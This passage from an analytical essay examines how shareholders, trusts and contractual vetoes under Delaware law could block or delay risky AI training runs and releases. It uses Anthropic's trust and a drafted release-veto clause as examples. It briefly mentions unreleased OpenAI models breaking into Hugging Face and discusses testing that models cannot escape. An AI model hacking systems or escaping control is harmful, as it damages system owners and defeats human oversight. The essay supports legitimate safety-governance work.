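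The trustees' defenders could answer that the trustees mainly choose directors, and that experience of running institutions helps with that. Bernanke, for example, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and is used to making unpopular decisions with incomplete information. The trustees can also ask specialists for help. This defence is weaker when it comes to judging a risk report, because somebody has to notice what Anthropic's own researchers have missed or played down.

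Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. The other trustees decide by majority vote whether to reappoint them, so a trustee who kept demanding action against the company could lose the position within a year. Longer terms would better protect a lone dissenter, but short terms let the trust quickly replace someone who turns out to lack the time or knowledge for the job.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. In October, days before the S-1 appeared, Bilanz reported that the trust's rules were still undisclosed, and loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement the trust had signed. The voting agreement could require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Any need for trustees to keep their discussions private doesn't explain why the terms of their power should be secret. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes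 Public*, asked on the eve of the closing who gets to say no when profit and caution conflict. Investors can't answer that without knowing the terms on which the trust can lose its power.

The trust may matter more after the founders leave. Class F will end 90 days after five of the seven founders have left. Holders of Class A shares will then elect three directors without the founders deciding the result, and the trust will still choose the other four. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL, so a hostile buyer would need several annual meetings to win all the seats open to it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By then, its members will probably be people whom the current trustees or their successors have not yet chosen.

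## Which arrangements would give a say over a risky training run or release?

Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's board, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release. Few labs would offer an outside investor either power. A lab might more readily give an investor a veto over a few dangerous models, and Delaware law now makes such a veto fairly easy to create. The veto probably wouldn't make the investor a controlling shareholder, with the legal duties that brings.

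### When is an owner in control?

Delaware's judges used to decide case by case who controlled a company. In 2024 one of them treated Elon Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder in the negotiation of his pay, although he held only 21.9% of the votes.

The state legislature set a fixed definition in March 2025. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a controlling shareholder must pass at least one of three tests:

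- It has most of the votes in general board elections, or in electing directors who together hold most of the board's votes.
- It has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board.
- It has at least a third of the votes, as well as the power to manage the business, and together these make it as powerful as a majority shareholder.

Anthropic's trust, its founders' company and the OpenAI Foundation each pass the first test. A fund with 10% of the votes and a veto over releases passes none of the tests, but it could still become part of a "control group" by agreeing to act with others. For example, if founders just short of a majority signed a voting agreement with a fund that had enough votes to give them one, the founders and the fund would probably count as controlling the company together.

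The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 changes in February 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *Takeover Statutes* (2026) described a ruling in late August as one of the few so far to interpret the amended section.

A controlling shareholder now pays damages only for disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit. So a controlling trust that halted a harmless model by honest mistake would probably owe nothing. It would be at greater risk if it had a conflict of interest, such as shares in a competitor that gained from the halt, because the lab's other shareholders could argue that it had received a benefit they did not share.

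Judges and scholars disagree about what duties controlling shareholders owe when they vote. A 2024 ruling, discussed in *Contract Rights and Control* (Fisch and Solomon, 2025), held that a controller who votes to change the status quo must not intentionally harm the company. Fisch and Solomon have criticised that line of cases as a departure from tradition. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, replied in May 2026 that controllers have long owed such duties, according to *Controlling Stockholders* (2026). If Laster is right, Anthropic's trust would owe these duties if it removed directors to stop a release, but trying to prevent a disaster is hardly an attempt to harm the company.

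### Can a veto alone bring duties?

A minority investor who abuses a veto can face legal liability. *Skye Mineral* (Weinstein, de Wied and Jaffe, 2020) describes two investors who held 28% of a mining business and could veto all its borrowing and share sales. The other owners alleged that the pair blocked funding for a valuable project while their affiliates bought the company's debt at a discount, forced it into bankruptcy and bought its assets cheaply. A judge let the case go ahead, comparing the veto to "an on/off switch". Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* (2018) reports another case, in which a judge ruled after a trial that an investor in the software company Basho was liable as a controller.

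Courts have usually been more lenient. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Del. Courts Must Grapple With Efforts to Impose Fiduciary Duties* (2018) gives the example of a Morgans Hotel Group shareholder who used blocking rights while the company was in financial distress. The court did not treat the shareholder as a controller.

A veto over one dangerous model differs greatly from the veto at Skye Mineral, because it leaves a lab free to raise money and sell everything else. A veto over all purchases of computing power would be much more similar. These cases also came before the 2025 definition, and Skye Mineral was a limited liability company, which follows different rules. In a corporation today, an investor with 28% of the votes would not meet the one-third test.

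Fisch and Solomon think the new definition is too narrow because it considers only who chooses the board. They would also impose duties on a shareholder whose contract lets it displace the board's authority over the decision in dispute. A right to order a release would clearly displace that authority. A right to refuse one is harder to classify, since the board still decides what to propose but can't proceed without the shareholder's consent. Limiting the grounds for refusal would leave more of the decision with the board.

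### Charter or contract?

Just before it listed in 2014, the investment bank Moelis agreed by contract not to take 18 kinds of action, including hiring and firing key officers, without the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down many of these terms because state law leaves management to the board unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

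The legislature reversed that rule within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. A company can now promise current or future shareholders that it won't take a specified step without the approval of certain people or bodies. They apparently don't have to own shares, so an outside evaluator could hold part of a veto. The section also covers most older contracts, but not those already in litigation when it took effect, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

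In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court overturned the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the contract was open to challenge but not automatically void. The court didn't decide whether the contract was lawful. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2026) notes that shareholders can still challenge a particular use of such an agreement at any time. A lab's investors might therefore wait to sue until a holder first uses its agreement to block a model.

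A contract is quick to make because the board can sign it without a shareholder vote. The two sides can also keep its terms private. But a promise under section 122(18) is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter. Shareholders who wanted to end a veto might try to amend the charter to contradict it, so the contract should forbid such an amendment. It should also entitle the holder to a court order enforcing the veto, since money would be a poor remedy for a safety-minded owner who may lose nothing financially when a model harms the public.

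A charter right that belongs to a special class of shares is stronger. The company can't remove it without that class's vote, and other investors can read it before they buy. But shareholders must normally approve it, unless the charter already lets the board issue preferred shares on terms it chooses. A lab could put the veto in the charter and confidential details, such as test methods, in a contract.

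Either kind of veto should cover mergers explicitly. Richards, Layton & Finger describe a dispute between an optometrist, Bruce DiDonato, and the private equity firm that had bought most of his practice. The firm couldn't rewrite the management agreement without his approval. On the day a court confirmed this, the firm's managers created a new subsidiary and replaced the agreement by merging the subsidiary into the business. A judge upheld the merger because the approval clause did not mention mergers. The case concerned a limited liability company, but a lab's lawyers could try something similar.

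### A veto over a dangerous release

Suppose the imaginary lab agrees to the following clause:

> The company may not release a model that crosses a capability threshold in Schedule A until an independent evaluator reports that the safeguards in Schedule B work. The holder then has 30 days to object, on the ground that the evaluator missed a required test or that the results do not support the report. If the holder objects, the company may not release the model until a new report answers the objection or an arbitrator rejects it. If the holder does not object in time, the company may release the model.

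For the lab's hacking model, the threshold might be the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. The safeguards might include refusing dangerous requests, detecting customers who misuse the model and protecting it from theft. The evaluator would try to defeat each one.

If the lab alone sets the threshold, it can raise the threshold whenever a model gets close. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its safety policy show how quickly such documents can change. Schedule A could copy the lab's own thresholds on the day of signing. The lab could then tighten them by itself but would need the holder's consent to relax them. Fixed thresholds will become outdated, so the two sides would need to review them every year, and an outside body would settle any disagreement. The evaluator should also run the threshold tests, because a lab that tests its own model has a reason not to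 try very hard.

The holder needs to hear as soon as a model first crosses a threshold, before the lab has planned its launch. It also needs the evaluator's full report, including failed tests, and the 30 days should start only when the report arrives. The lab should have to give notice before any training run above an agreed size. The lab will want strict secrecy in return, with good reason. In the Skye Mineral case, the judge found it plausible that an investor's board observer had leaked confidential information to affiliates who used it against the company. A holder with shares in a listed lab might also have to stop trading them while it knows about an unreleased model.

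Internal use is the largest gap in a veto that covers only public releases. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still unreleased. But if internal use counted as release, the lab's engineers would have to wait weeks to work with their best model, which could slow all their research. As a compromise, the lab could skip the 30-day wait and use the model internally once the evaluator had checked that it couldn't escape or be stolen. Giving a copy to a partner or a government agency should count as a release.

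A lab could also try to avoid a veto by calling a new system an update to an approved one, or by releasing a weaker model with tools that make it just as dangerous. Courts may read a veto narrowly in such cases. Richards, Layton & Finger describe how the eye-care company Alcon tried to stop a biotech company, Aurion, from listing its shares. Aurion needed more shares to sell, but its charter barred it from changing its number of authorised shares "directly or indirectly" without Alcon's consent. Aurion merged its existing shares into a smaller number, which freed up enough authorised shares for the sale. In January 2025 a judge ruled that it didn't need Alcon's consent for this.

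Aurion's charter already contained the word "indirectly", so general language against evasion may not be enough. The safety veto should cover any system that crosses a threshold, whatever it is called, and explicitly include updates, combinations of models, added tools and releases through affiliates. Broader coverage will mean that harmless changes need testing more often.

The hardest case is a competitor releasing a similar model first. Ending the veto at that point would let the lab follow the least careful company in the industry, but keeping it unchanged might lose the lab customers without making anyone much safer. The clause could cut the holder's time to ten days after a competitor's release but still require the evaluator's report, because a second dangerous model can add to the harm, especially if it is cheaper or has weaker safeguards.

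A 30-day wait can be expensive. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $5.5 billion every 30 days. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, the wait would cost about $550 million in sales, though some customers would buy later.

### What each instrument can stop

The table assumes a Delaware lab where the founders control the general vote. "Block" means the holder can stop the decision as long as its conditions last, and "delay" means the holder can only slow it down.

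| Instrument | Starting a training run | Releasing a model | Weakening the safety policy | Selling the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stake | Persuade: it has no vote and no right to notice | Persuade: the holder can criticise or sell | Persuade: the policy is not part of the charter | Be informed: Delaware requires notice of a merger vote |
| Small voting stake | Persuade: shareholders don't vote on training | Persuade: the holder can vote against directors later | Persuade: the board can ignore a shareholder proposal | Be informed: the holder gets notice and a vote, but the founders decide |
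| Narrow veto, as drafted above | Be informed: the lab must give notice of large runs | Block: the lab needs a sound report first | Block: but only for the listed thresholds and safeguards | Be informed: blocking a sale would need another clause |
| Right to elect most directors | Block: the directors can stop the run | Block: the directors can halt the release | Block: the directors can keep the old policy | Block: a merger needs the board's approval |
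| Vesting condition | Persuade: executives can go ahead and lose stock | Persuade: skipping tests costs executives stock | Persuade: pay can depend on keeping the old policy | Persuade: pay can reward refusing a careless buyer |
| Staged funding | Delay: if the lab needs the next payment for the run | Delay: if the lab needs the money and must pass tests to get it | Be informed: the contract can require notice | Persuade: a buyer can replace the money |

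Only owners who can elect most of the directors can block a training run, and even their power to do so depends on what the directors are told. Owners who can elect only one or two directors mainly get information and a chance to argue.

A veto over training is hard to write because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It would have to depend on something the lab knows in advance, such as how much computing power the run will use. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, since better methods let labs build more capable models with the same amount. The lab could instead agree to test partly trained versions at set points and pause if one crossed a threshold. Each pause would leave expensive chips idle unless the lab had other work for them.

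A sale can weaken vesting conditions if it makes the stock vest early. Richards, Layton & Finger describe an incentive plan at the drugmaker Paratek whose payouts vested automatically on a change of control. A similar term at a lab could pay executives before anyone knew whether their models were safe. The award should keep its safety conditions after a sale, though a buyer might then pay less for the company.

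### What can defeat a formal right?

Staff can make a veto useless by leaving, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023. Staff are more likely to accept a delay if they knew the rule when they joined and can read the evaluator's reasons. Publishing those reasons could help competitors or hackers, so the lab might have to show staff more than it shows the public. Some researchers would also avoid a lab where an outsider could delay their work. Weiss warns that unusual structures may make it harder to attract the talent and capital that responsible development needs.

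A lab that is short of money will press the holder to approve a release. The lab could prepare for a delay by keeping a cash reserve and refusing funding that depends on launch dates or revenue targets. In the example above, a six-month delay would cost about $3.3 billion in sales, which Anthropic could easily set aside. A young lab might have to sell more shares or train a smaller model to build a reserve, and the investors who offered the best price might insist on revenue targets.

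Investors may also have the power to end the veto. A lab could require six months' notice before they do so, and could keep the veto in force for any model already under review. Investors would probably pay less for their shares, since a mistaken veto could cost them half a year of sales. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors can't remove, so a veto that investors can end after a delay may be the most that a safety-minded owner can get.

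A private veto cannot override a binding government order. A government might demand a blocked model for its own agencies, or want a lab to keep operating for economic reasons, as the consent rights at U.S. Steel require. The veto's terms could make an exception only for written orders with legal force, and require the lab to tell the veto holder about them where the law allows. A lab that insisted on a formal order each time officials asked informally could lose government contracts.

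The holder may also lack the knowledge or the nerve to object. A small foundation may hesitate to hold up a product worth billions. The lab could pay for technical advisers and lawyers for the holder, and agree to cover the holder's costs if other shareholders sue. A large lab could easily afford a few million dollars a year, but the money should go into a separate fund in advance so that the lab can't cut it off during a dispute.

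The holder also needs less courage under the draft clause. If the evaluator finds that the safeguards don't work, the model stays blocked even if the holder does nothing. The holder has to act only when it distrusts a favourable report. But an overcautious evaluator could hold up a harmless model. Letting the holder waive the requirement would solve that problem, but the lab's managers, staff and investors would then know to pressure the holder for a waiver.
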